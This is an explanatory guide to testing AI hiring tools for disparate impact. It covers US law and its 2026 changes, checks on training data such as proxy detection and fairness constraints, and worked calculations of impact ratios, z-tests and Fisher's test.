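# Testing AI hiring systems for bias: the evidence vendors can offer and how disparate impact assessments are repeated

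## How AI hiring tools screen applicants and what disparate impact means

AI hiring systems are programs that score, rank or reject job applicants, or recommend which ones a recruiter should interview. One vendor often sells the same system to many employers, so a flaw in it can affect applicants across a whole line of work. Testing such a system for bias means finding out whether its outcomes differ by sex, race or age and, if so, whether the demands of the job explain the difference.

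In the United States, most of this testing is based on disparate impact, also known as adverse impact. This occurs when a hiring practice that appears neutral selects one protected group at a substantially lower rate than another, regardless of the employer's intent. Courts developed the concept in cases about written tests and diploma requirements, long before employers used software to score résumés. It is still part of the law, but during 2026 the federal agencies that used to enforce it began dismantling their own rules for applying it.

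### One application, from upload to decision

For example, a woman might apply online for a claims handler job at an insurance company. She answers a few fixed questions, such as whether she holds a license and can work weekends, and uploads her résumé. Software extracts her past employers, dates, degrees and skills. A scoring model then gives that record a score, say 74 out of 100, meant to show how well she fits the job. The insurer has set a cut-off of 70, so her name appears on a recruiter's screen with a label such as "strong match." The recruiter, who may have one afternoon to review several hundred names, decides whether to call her. If the recruiter calls, an interview follows, and then an offer or a rejection.

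A disparity can enter at any of these points. The question about weekends may remove more mothers than fathers before the model scores anyone. The extraction software may misread a foreign degree. Vendors train many scoring models on past employment records, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis for employers, warns that a model can reproduce or amplify the disparities in those records. After scoring, recruiters may read only the top of the list, or overrule the software more often for some applicants than for others.

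The cut-off score can affect whether a tool shows a disparity, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like an administrative setting. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 men and 500 women apply. At a cut-off of 60, 300 men and 270 women pass, so the selection rates (the share of each group that advances) are 60 and 54 percent. The employer then raises the cut-off to 80, and 100 men and 60 women pass, which lowers the rates to 20 and 12 percent. Although nobody's score has changed, the women's rate has dropped from 90 percent of the men's to 60 percent, which is below the four-fifths (80 percent) mark that US practice treats as a reason for scrutiny. Two employers can therefore get different results from the same tool, and a vendor's statement that the tool shows no disparity means little unless it specifies the cut-off.

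Scoring a résumé is only one way to produce the number. Four kinds of tool are common, and they go wrong in different places.

- Résumé scorers compare the contents of a résumé with the job description, or with the résumés of people the employer hired before. Employment gaps, college names and hobbies can all act as stand-ins for sex, race or age.
- Assessment games give the applicant short computer tasks, such as memorizing a sequence or deciding when to stop taking a risk. Software converts reaction times and choices into traits like attention, and may compare the result with that of current employees. A task that rewards fast reactions can put older applicants at a disadvantage, whether or not the job calls for speed.
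- Recorded interviews put set questions to the applicant on camera. The software transcribes the answers and scores the text, and in some products the voice as well. If the transcription is worse for some accents, the error carries through to the score.
- Language-model screeners use a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. The model receives the job description, the résumé and instructions in ordinary prose, and returns a score or ranking, often with written reasons. Those reasons are further output from the same model, and they need not describe what produced the score.

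Several parties control how an AI hiring tool is built, used and assessed. The vendor chooses the training data and the model, and decides when to update the model and what the system records. The employer writes the job description, sets the questions and the cut-off, and decides how much weight recruiters give the score. It also knows whom it hired and how well they did the work, which the vendor usually doesn't. The auditor who assesses the tool chooses the tests and words the findings, but depends on the vendor and the employer for data. Screening tools built on language models often involve a fourth party, the model's developer, which may replace the model on its own schedule. A vendor can therefore show how its model behaved on some set of applicants, but showing what happened to the people who applied for a particular job with a particular cut-off requires the employer's records.

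### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the insurer could commit either with the same software. Configuring the tool to lower women's scores would be disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. If the tool instead deducted points from every applicant with a gap of more than a year between jobs, regardless of sex, and women in the applicant pool had more such gaps, fewer of them would pass. That would be a disparate impact, which can be unlawful even if nobody at the insurer or the vendor intended it.

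*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a similar case that did not involve AI. A trucking company turned women away as drivers solely because of their results on a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. In 2021 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, used disparate impact law to secure relief for them. Charlotte Burrows chaired the EEOC at the time.

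The governing statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, covers age, and the Court extended disparate impact to it in 2005.

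A Title VII disparate impact case that reaches judgment has three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, lists the steps mostly in the words of the statute in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

1. The applicant must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact." A lopsided workforce is not enough. In a 1989 case about an Alaska salmon cannery, the Supreme Court rejected a comparison of who held which jobs and required the workers to identify the practice responsible.
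2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Title VII does not define either phrase, and much of the current dispute is about how much proof they demand.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another selection method that serves its purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

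Each step calls for different evidence about an AI tool. The first requires evidence of whether the weekend question, the model, the cut-off or the recruiter produced the difference, which an employer cannot determine if it keeps only final hiring totals. The second requires evidence of validity, meaning that a score measures or predicts something the job requires. At the third, software makes more alternatives available, because a vendor can often produce another version of a model, or an employer another cut-off, for far less than it would cost to write a new paper exam.

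### What the Uniform Guidelines did

In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which turned the legal test into a procedure employers could follow. Employers were to track selection outcomes by race, sex and ethnic group. If a selection procedure had an adverse impact, its use was treated as discrimination unless the employer had validated it by the Guidelines' standards. The Guidelines did not require validity studies for other procedures.

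The Uniform Guidelines recognized three kinds of validity evidence. Criterion-related evidence consists of data showing that scores predict or correlate with important elements of work behavior. Content evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct evidence shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well, such as attention to detail. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence.

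Federal agencies relied on this framework for decades to bring disparate impact claims and obtain large settlements, according to Daily Report. In January 2025, the EEOC (2025) was still asking the White House budget office to extend the Guidelines' information collection for three more years without change. Seventeen months later, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's whole approach unconstitutional.

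### The constitutional dispute

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 had by then directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability, and the EEOC had stopped, according to the law firm Ogletree. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted and applied them. The office answered on June 9 that they were not.

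The Office's lawyers start from the settled doctrine that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, and that a law with unequal effects violates that guarantee only if it has a discriminatory purpose. They then argue that nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that faces liability for unequal results will start to manage those results, which means making decisions by race. Their chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outperformed the others. They conclude that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure private employers into doing so.

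The Office reads the statute as a tool for detecting hidden intent, rather than striking it down, and attaches three conditions. First, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and common selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related from the outset. Second, the plaintiff must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity. Third, the plaintiff must prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and be equally effective, taking cost into account. On this reading, the Guidelines' validation rules are unlawful because they demand far more of employers than Title VII does. The Office expressly left age discrimination law out of its analysis.

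The two standards require very different evidence for a résumé scorer. If the tool produces a disparity, the Guidelines require the employer to have a study linking its scores to the job, while under the opinion a plausible explanation of why the scores should relate to the job would probably be enough.

A group of former EEOC officials, including Burrows and another former chair, Jenny Yang, replied on July 1. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a summary for employers by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes their arguments. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They say that Supreme Court decisions over many years have treated the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on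 Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about drawing electoral districts by race. They also object that the Justice Department cites no evidence that the established reading pushes employers into race-based decisions, and they fear that a presumption of job-relatedness would let employers use AI screening tools that nobody has adequately validated.

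The former officials have the stronger argument on at least one point about the statute's text. When the Office's lawyers quote the third step, they insert the words "an equally effective" in square brackets, drawing that requirement from Supreme Court decisions. Both sides have less evidence about how employers behave. New Haven threw out a test in response to a disparity, but the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact suit. The Office takes this as proof that the pressure on employers exists even where no liability would have followed. It could equally be proof that existing law already punishes the race-based response. Burrows points to employers who instead replaced arbitrary height and weight rules or unnecessary degree requirements with criteria more closely related to the work. Neither Burrows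 nor the Office offers figures on how often employers respond in either way.

Both camps hold that disparate impact law protects majority and minority applicants alike, and both accept that an employer may keep a job-related requirement that produces unequal results. They disagree about how strong the proof of job-relatedness must be and who has to supply it. The Supreme Court declined to decide the constitutional question in *Ricci* and has not settled it since.

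### Where the federal rules stand

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that this Office of Legal Counsel opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and is not a court ruling or a statute. The opinion's effects have come through the agencies.

The first rescission, on June 30, 2026, withdrew the EEOC's guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, which is separate from the Uniform Guidelines. In a rule that took effect on July 31, the federal government's personnel office, OPM, cited the June opinion and removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. It kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The law firm NT Lakis advised private employers that they did not need to change how they reviewed or validated their procedures, because the EEOC's own version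 of the Guidelines remained valid.

The EEOC plans to rescind that version too, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, so an employer or vendor that cites the Guidelines today is citing a text that is still in force. Sources differ on how the agency will rescind it. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's guide to the agency's regulatory agenda, lists the rescission as a final rule. Seyfarth, another law firm, reported that Lucas said the commission expected to address the issues in a future proposal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review.

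On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the annual EEO-1 report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Since 1966, large private employers, generally those with 100 or more employees, had reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category. In its July proposal, the EEOC (2026) argued that collecting this data en masse, without any allegation, may encourage employers to discriminate against people they do not regard as minorities, and that investigators could still request an employer's records after someone filed a charge. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted no, said at the meeting: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, a former EEOC general counsel, told NPR that the reports had helped the agency quickly work out which employers to look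 at.

Losing the EEO-1 reports has a limited effect on the testing of hiring tools, because the reports counted employees rather than applicants and so could not show whom a screening tool had rejected. Selection rates still have to be calculated from the employer's own applicant records, as they were before the vote. Federal investigators do lose an early sign of which employers to ask for those records.

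### What remains in force

Title VII still contains the 1991 disparate impact provisions, and only Congress or the courts can change what they require. Applicants can still sue under them regardless of what the EEOC enforces, and state and local agencies can enforce parallel laws, some of them stricter, as Husch Blackwell notes. States including California and New Jersey have enacted or proposed rules on AI hiring tools, and some jurisdictions prohibit tools that have a disparate impact unless business necessity justifies them, according to Daily Report. Employers may also still need applicants' demographic data to comply with certain state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

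Now that the EEOC no longer pursues disparate impact cases, private plaintiffs matter more. They generally sue the employer that used the tool, although in *Mobley v. Workday* an applicant has sued the vendor. Employers can now cite the Justice Department's June opinion in their defense, but judges are free to reject its reasoning, so neither side can be sure whether a court will follow it or the older reading. Under either reading, the plaintiff has to tie the disparity to a particular practice. For an AI tool, that requires records of who applied, what score each person received, where the cut-off was and what the recruiter did next.

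## Testing the training data

The scores in an employer's records come from a model that rates people using patterns in the examples its developers gave it. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a typical case. The developers collect the résumés of current employees and a measure of how well each did the job, such as sales numbers. Software finds the keywords that successful employees tended to use and builds a formula that predicts from a résumé how well an applicant would do the job.

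Training data can produce a disparity even if nobody writes a rule about sex or race. The examples may include few women, or managers may have underrated the women who are included. The features (the facts about each person that the model uses) may also be proxies, meaning that they stand in for a protected characteristic. A graduation year indicates age to within a few years, and a women's college indicates sex. Career gaps and hobbies are weaker proxies on their own, but a model can combine many weak proxies into a strong one.

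Amazon's résumé tool is the best-known example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 2018) reports that a team at the company began building programs in 2014 that gave applicants one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018). By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*). By the time Amazon shut the project down, the tool was also returning almost random results.

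### How pymetrics trained its models

Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments that changed owners in 2022, has disclosed more about its training method than most vendors, and two papers by outside researchers describe it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reports an audit that pymetrics paid for. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the vendor's live data. The method had four steps.

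1. The employer chose at least 50 current employees in the role, usually people it rated as high performers. They played a set of short games, and software turned their play into 64 numerical features. These employees were the positive examples.
2. pymetrics drew random profiles from its database of past players as negative examples, to approximate the people who might apply.
3. A classifier learned to tell the two sets apart.
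4. pymetrics tested the result on a third set, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race.

Nobody in the comparison set had tried the job and failed, so the classifier learned how the chosen employees differed from players in general. Those differences may or may not be what made the employees good at their work. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

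An unbalanced choice of employees can lead the model to favor a trait that doesn't matter for the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women play one game fast, and that speed has no bearing on the job. The employer submits 45 men and 5 women who are fast at the same rates, so 27 of the men and 2 of the women are fast, or 58 percent of the employees. In a comparison set that is half men and half women, 50 percent are fast. Because speed helps to distinguish the employees from the comparison set, the classifier scores fast players higher. If speed alone decided who advanced, women would have an impact ratio of 0.67 (40 percent divided by 60), even though the model had no information about anyone's sex. If the employer had submitted 25 men and 25 women, half of them would have been fast, as in the comparison set, and speed would not have helped the classifier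 tell the two groups apart.

### Counting groups by job and by label

The simplest test of training data is to count how many people from each group it contains, separately for each job and for each label (the outcome the model learns to predict). Totals can be misleading, as in this invented data set.

| Job | Men | Men labeled successful | Women | Women labeled successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
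| Engineer | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Customer service | 50 | 15 (30%) | 450 | 225 (50%) |
| Both | 500 | 240 (48%) | 500 | 240 (48%) |

A model for engineers has only 15 successful women to learn from, and women in its data are much less likely than men to count as successes, even though the bottom row looks ideal.

The count should include missing values. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues found in their full audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that Black players tended to have more missing game features than others. The vendor's software filled each gap with the median for all players, which could misrepresent how members of a group play. The auditors refilled the gaps in the test data using six other methods, and the model still passed the four-fifths test at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so the problem did little harm in this case. *Applied and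 Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that organizations routinely document patterns of missing data.

A vendor may be unable to count the people of each sex and race in its training data. The employee data that pymetrics used for training did not include sex or race, and employers may refuse to supply this information for reasons of privacy and consent. If 45 of the 50 employees in the training data were men, only the employer would then be able to find out.

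### Checking what the label records

"Successful" can mean that a recruiter called the applicant, that a manager gave the employee a high rating, or that the employee sold a lot. Only sales are fairly direct evidence of performance. Vendors often have little choice about which of these to predict. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of assessment vendors, found that the choices of prediction target and training data were linked, depending on where the data came from.

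A model trained on callbacks learns to imitate recruiters. If a recruiter favored men, the model can reproduce that preference through hobbies or writing style, as *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) points out. Testing a label, such as a callback or a manager's rating, means finding out who assigned it and on what basis, then comparing it with something that person did not control. For example, managers' ratings of an insurer's claims handlers could be compared with the number of claims each handler closed and the errors that later reviews found. If women have lower ratings than men with the same record, the ratings partly reflect the managers' opinions. Labels for applicants the employer rejected can't be checked this way, because those applicants have no record in the job.

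When no model met pymetrics' standards for both accuracy and fairness, the company's job analyst could also go back to the employer and change the label by reworking the criteria for which employees counted as successful. That may correct a poor definition of success, but a buyer should ask how many definitions the vendor and employer tried.

### Predicting group membership from neutral features

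A vendor might delete names, pronouns and photographs and describe the remaining features as neutral. Its data scientists can check this by training a second model to predict each applicant's sex from those features, then testing it on people it was not trained on. If the predictions are accurate, the hiring model could pick up the same information.

Parasurama and Sedoc ran this test on résumés from eight US technology firms. Because men and women often do different work, they first paired 174,000 men's résumés with women's résumés that had similar experience, degrees and skills. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

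| What the researchers removed | Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names and identifiers | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same items | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling features | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling features | Language model | 0.54 |

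Removing hobbies made almost no difference, and a model that also uses context recovered much of the information the deletions had hidden. The last two rows probably overstate how well the deletions worked, because the researchers did not retrain the guessing model after each one, and a retrained model might have picked up other clues.

Current general-purpose language models can make such guesses without special training. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave language models anonymized résumés written for Singapore, with added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a group. The models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 for sex and from 0.93 to nearly 1 for ethnicity. One model could identify ethnicity from the stated languages alone, but it identified sex mainly from activities and hobbies.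 The researchers chose stereotyped details, which real résumés may lack.

Deleting the language field does not solve the problem either. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76 percent of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9 to 69 percent when the cues were faint. A test that uses only obvious cues will therefore miss these differences between models.

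Wording alone can reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined anonymized German résumés written by language models, with gendered terms replaced. The neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) remained a consistent marker of the women's résumés for all three model families, while ethnicity was only weakly detectable. Gender was much harder to detect in recommendation letters from a medical residency program. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports 63 percent accuracy in predicting sex, and 60 percent after removing the most telling words.

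These experiments cover sex and ethnicity, but a vendor that knows applicants' ages can run the same test on applicants over and under 40. Deleting the graduation year is unlikely to hide an applicant's age, because the length of the work history also indicates it.

A good guess shows that a hiring model could use the information, but not that it does. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on shortlisting, and scores for the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most of their models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a disparity to appear. Tan and colleagues did find unequal outcomes in their experiment.

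### Removing and changing suspect features

The next test measures whether a suspect feature affects who advances. The vendor trains the model with and without the feature, then compares the selection rates. In a hypothetical case in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a screening algorithm suggests hiring 60 men and 40 women when it has each applicant's college major, and 50 of each when it does not. Retraining matters because a model trained without the feature may give more weight to another that carries the same information. The vendor can also change a single value, such as a graduation year, and score the same applicant again.

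Removing every feature that differs between groups is rarely practical. In the pymetrics audit, between 30 and 47 percent of the game features differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test. Before training, the vendor's software showed its data scientists how features correlated with gender and let them exclude the most strongly correlated ones by hand.

Parasurama and Sedoc could delete words until the AUROC for guessing sex fell to about 0.7 without making their screening model less accurate. Deleting more words reduced its accuracy, which they measured as agreement with recruiters' past callbacks. If those recruiters were biased, some of that reduction came from the model no longer reproducing their bias, so this test depends on having checked the label first.

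### Fairness constraints in training

A vendor can build a fairness requirement into training instead of deleting features. Free software packages such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn include two common methods for doing this (*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 2026).

Reweighing changes how much each example counts. Among the invented engineers above, 48 percent have the label "successful." If success were unrelated to sex, 24 of the 50 women would have that label, but only 15 do. The software counts each of those 15 women as 1.6 people (24 divided by 15) and each of the other 35 women as 0.74 (26 divided by 35). The same calculation gives 0.96 for each successful man and 1.04 for each of the other men. With these weights, the success rate is 48 percent in both groups.

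Adversarial debiasing sets two models against each other. One predicts the job label, while the other tries to guess the applicant's sex from the first model's output. Training minimizes

*prediction error − λ × guessing error*

so the first model improves by predicting well and by leaving the second with little to go on. The developers choose λ, which determines how much accuracy they will give up.

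Both methods require data on which group each person in the training data belongs to, and neither corrects biased labels. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes how Sariola and colleagues analyzed data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. After the researchers equalized success rates between groups, their classifiers looked unbiased by the usual measures. But when they corrected the biased labels in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained.

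Since pymetrics lacked group data for employees, it applied its constraint when choosing among models. Its software tried combinations of features, tested each resulting model on the third data set, and looked for the most accurate one with an impact ratio above 0.8. The final model had to pass with the cut-off at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. Wilson and colleagues tried to defeat this check by submitting employee data that overrepresented groups such as white men. The search either found a model that passed or stopped without one.

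The audit gives good evidence that the check worked as pymetrics described for sex and race separately. It did not cover age or combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. The third data set consisted of people who had applied to the vendor's earlier clients and agreed to state their sex and race, and the audit could not show that they resembled the applicants for any particular job. pymetrics showed the auditors that its players came from 191 countries and that its models covered 16 of 23 major occupational groups, but a varied database can still be a poor match for the applicants at one warehouse in Ohio.

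Another reason for caution is that the software used the same data set to guide its search and to approve the winning model, so that model will tend to look slightly better on that data than on new people. pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants after deployment and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not examine this process. Bommasani and colleagues later found disparate impact in some live positions despite the constraint.

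### When another company trained the language model

A vendor that builds its screener on another company's language model usually cannot inspect the model's training text. That text also contains nothing like a set of 50 employees labeled for success, so there is no direct equivalent of counting groups by job or checking the label. Bias is still a risk. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models inherit social biases from their training text and can amplify them.

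The vendor can ask the developer for documentation. A datasheet describes where a data set came from and how people assembled it, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and test results. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, view such documents as a complement to measuring outcomes, not a substitute. *Applied and Filtered* recommends that buyers of third-party systems require access to documentation, evaluation results and operational data in their procurement terms.

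Several data tests are still possible without the developer's help:

- If the vendor trained the model further on its own examples, or put sample résumés with scores into the instructions, it can count those examples by group and check their labels.
- It can try to predict sex, race or age from the text that reaches the model. Where the system converts résumés into lists of numbers for comparison, it can run the same test on the numbers.
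- It can remove or alter a feature and compare the scores.
- It can document the résumés it uses for testing, including which jobs and groups they represent.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, and its Article 10 sets duties for their data, although the EU has postponed those duties. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the law requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. The European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out these qualifications, summarizing the standard as training, validation and testing data that are relevant, representative and free of errors.

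Developers must also manage the data in ways that suit the system's purpose. INNOQ's *Article 10 — Data and Data Governance* lists what this covers, including design choices, where the data came from, how developers prepared it, and what they assumed it measures. Developers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data and examine it for possible bias. For a hiring tool, the most important assumption to write down is that a high rating or a callback indicates a good employee.

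Article 10 sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. It covers testing data as well as training data, so a vendor that only writes instructions for a purchased model must still account for the data it tests with. Counting groups by race requires sensitive personal data, which the Act lets developers use only under specific conditions.

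## Calculating disparate impact from hiring records

Tests on training data show how a hiring tool might come to favor one group. To find out whether it has, an assessor needs records of the tool's decisions. The records need one row per applicant, giving the job, the date, the score, the outcome and the applicant's sex, race and age. The arithmetic takes minutes, and most of the judgment goes into choosing which rows to count and deciding which conclusions the result supports.

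1. Define the pool (whose applications count) and the decision (what counts as advancing).
2. Attach a group label to each applicant, and count the people who have none.
3. Calculate each group's selection rate.
4. Divide each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.
5. Test whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.
6. Interpret the ratio and the test together, taking account of the cut-off and the size of the pool.

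Steps 3 and 4 follow the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines, which are still in force.

### Choosing the pool and the decision

Suppose the insurer hiring claims handlers wants to test its scoring model for a disparity. The pool is everyone the model scored, and the decision is whether the score reached 70. Applicants whom the weekend question had already screened out belong in a separate test of that question. To test the whole hiring process, the insurer would use everyone who applied as the pool, and the decision is whether they received a job offer.

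The impact ratio can differ between the whole hiring process and a single stage. *Applied and Filtered* examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 percent of the people who registered and 49.8 percent of those hired. The impact ratio was about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio by gender was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies usually look at single stages only if the whole process shows a disparity, so they would probably have missed this one. A court might have considered it, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that screens out one group at an earlier stage.

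The EEOC defines an applicant as anyone who has shown an interest in being considered. The calculation excludes people who withdraw, but the employer should keep their records, because it may have to justify a requirement that drives away more of one group than another. For example, if older applicants abandon a long set of assessment games more often than younger ones, the selection rates of those who finish will not show it.

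The assessor should also count each person once per job. Bommasani and colleagues explain that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who applied three times in that period had the same results each time. Treating those applications as three independent decisions would overstate the evidence.

### From counts to an impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 men and 600 women apply, and 500 of the men and 234 of the women reach the cut-off. The two formulas are:

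*selection rate = number who advanced ÷ number who applied*

*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group*

The men's selection rate is 50 percent and the women's is 39 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.39 ÷ 0.50 = 0.78. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

When there are more than two groups, each group's ratio is its hiring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an EEOC example, an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio is below the four-fifths threshold, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

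A ratio above 0.8 does not prove legal compliance, though vendors sometimes present it as proof. Raghavan and Kim reviewed the case law in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* and concluded that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Courts have let cases proceed with ratios above 0.8 and rejected others with ratios below it, particularly where few people applied. They rely more on tests of statistical significance.

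### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

Even if a tool gave men and women the same chance of advancing, their selection rates would rarely match exactly. The pooled two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

*z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Among the 1,600 applicants above, 734 advanced, so p is 0.459. The denominator is 0.0257, so z is 0.11 ÷ 0.0257, or about 4.3.

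If men and women had the same chance, z would be at least 1.96 in either direction about 5 percent of the time, and at least 4.3 about twice in 100,000 times. Bommasani and colleagues counted a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, uses a threshold of 2.0 in its *Employee Selection Procedures*, last updated in 2019. It generally would not pursue a low ratio without evidence that the disparity was both statistically and practically significant. Some assessors instead report a chi-square test, which *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* describes as typical for large pools. With two groups, the two tests are equivalent because chi-square is the square of z.

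The z-test uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when the numbers are small. For pools of fewer than 30 people, OFCCP switches to Fisher's exact test and treats a p-value below 0.025 as significant. Fisher's test takes the size of each group and the number of jobs as given, then calculates how often allocating those jobs at random would give the disadvantaged group as few as it actually received, or fewer. Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the firm had chosen the five at random, women would have received two jobs or fewer exactly half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. At a firm ten times larger with the same rates, z is 1.6, which is still not significant.

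The 30-person threshold is only a convention. If 2,000 people apply and four get offers, the approximation is poor despite the size of the pool, and Fisher's test is the safer choice.

### Reading the ratio and the test together

The ratio measures the size of a disparity, and the z-test measures how unlikely a disparity at least that large would be by chance alone. Either can flag a disparity when the other does not, as these invented pools show. The last column gives how many more women would have advanced if women had advanced at the men's rate.

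| Applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 234 of 600 (39%) | 0.78 | 4.3 | 66 |
| 32 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 0.67 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 of 50,000 (50%) | 24,000 of 50,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 6.3 | 1,000 |

In the pool of 1,600, the disparity is large by the four-fifths rule and very unlikely to be due to chance. That is enough to ask the employer to show that the cut-off and the score relate to the job. It does not prove why the women scored lower, or that the employer broke the law.

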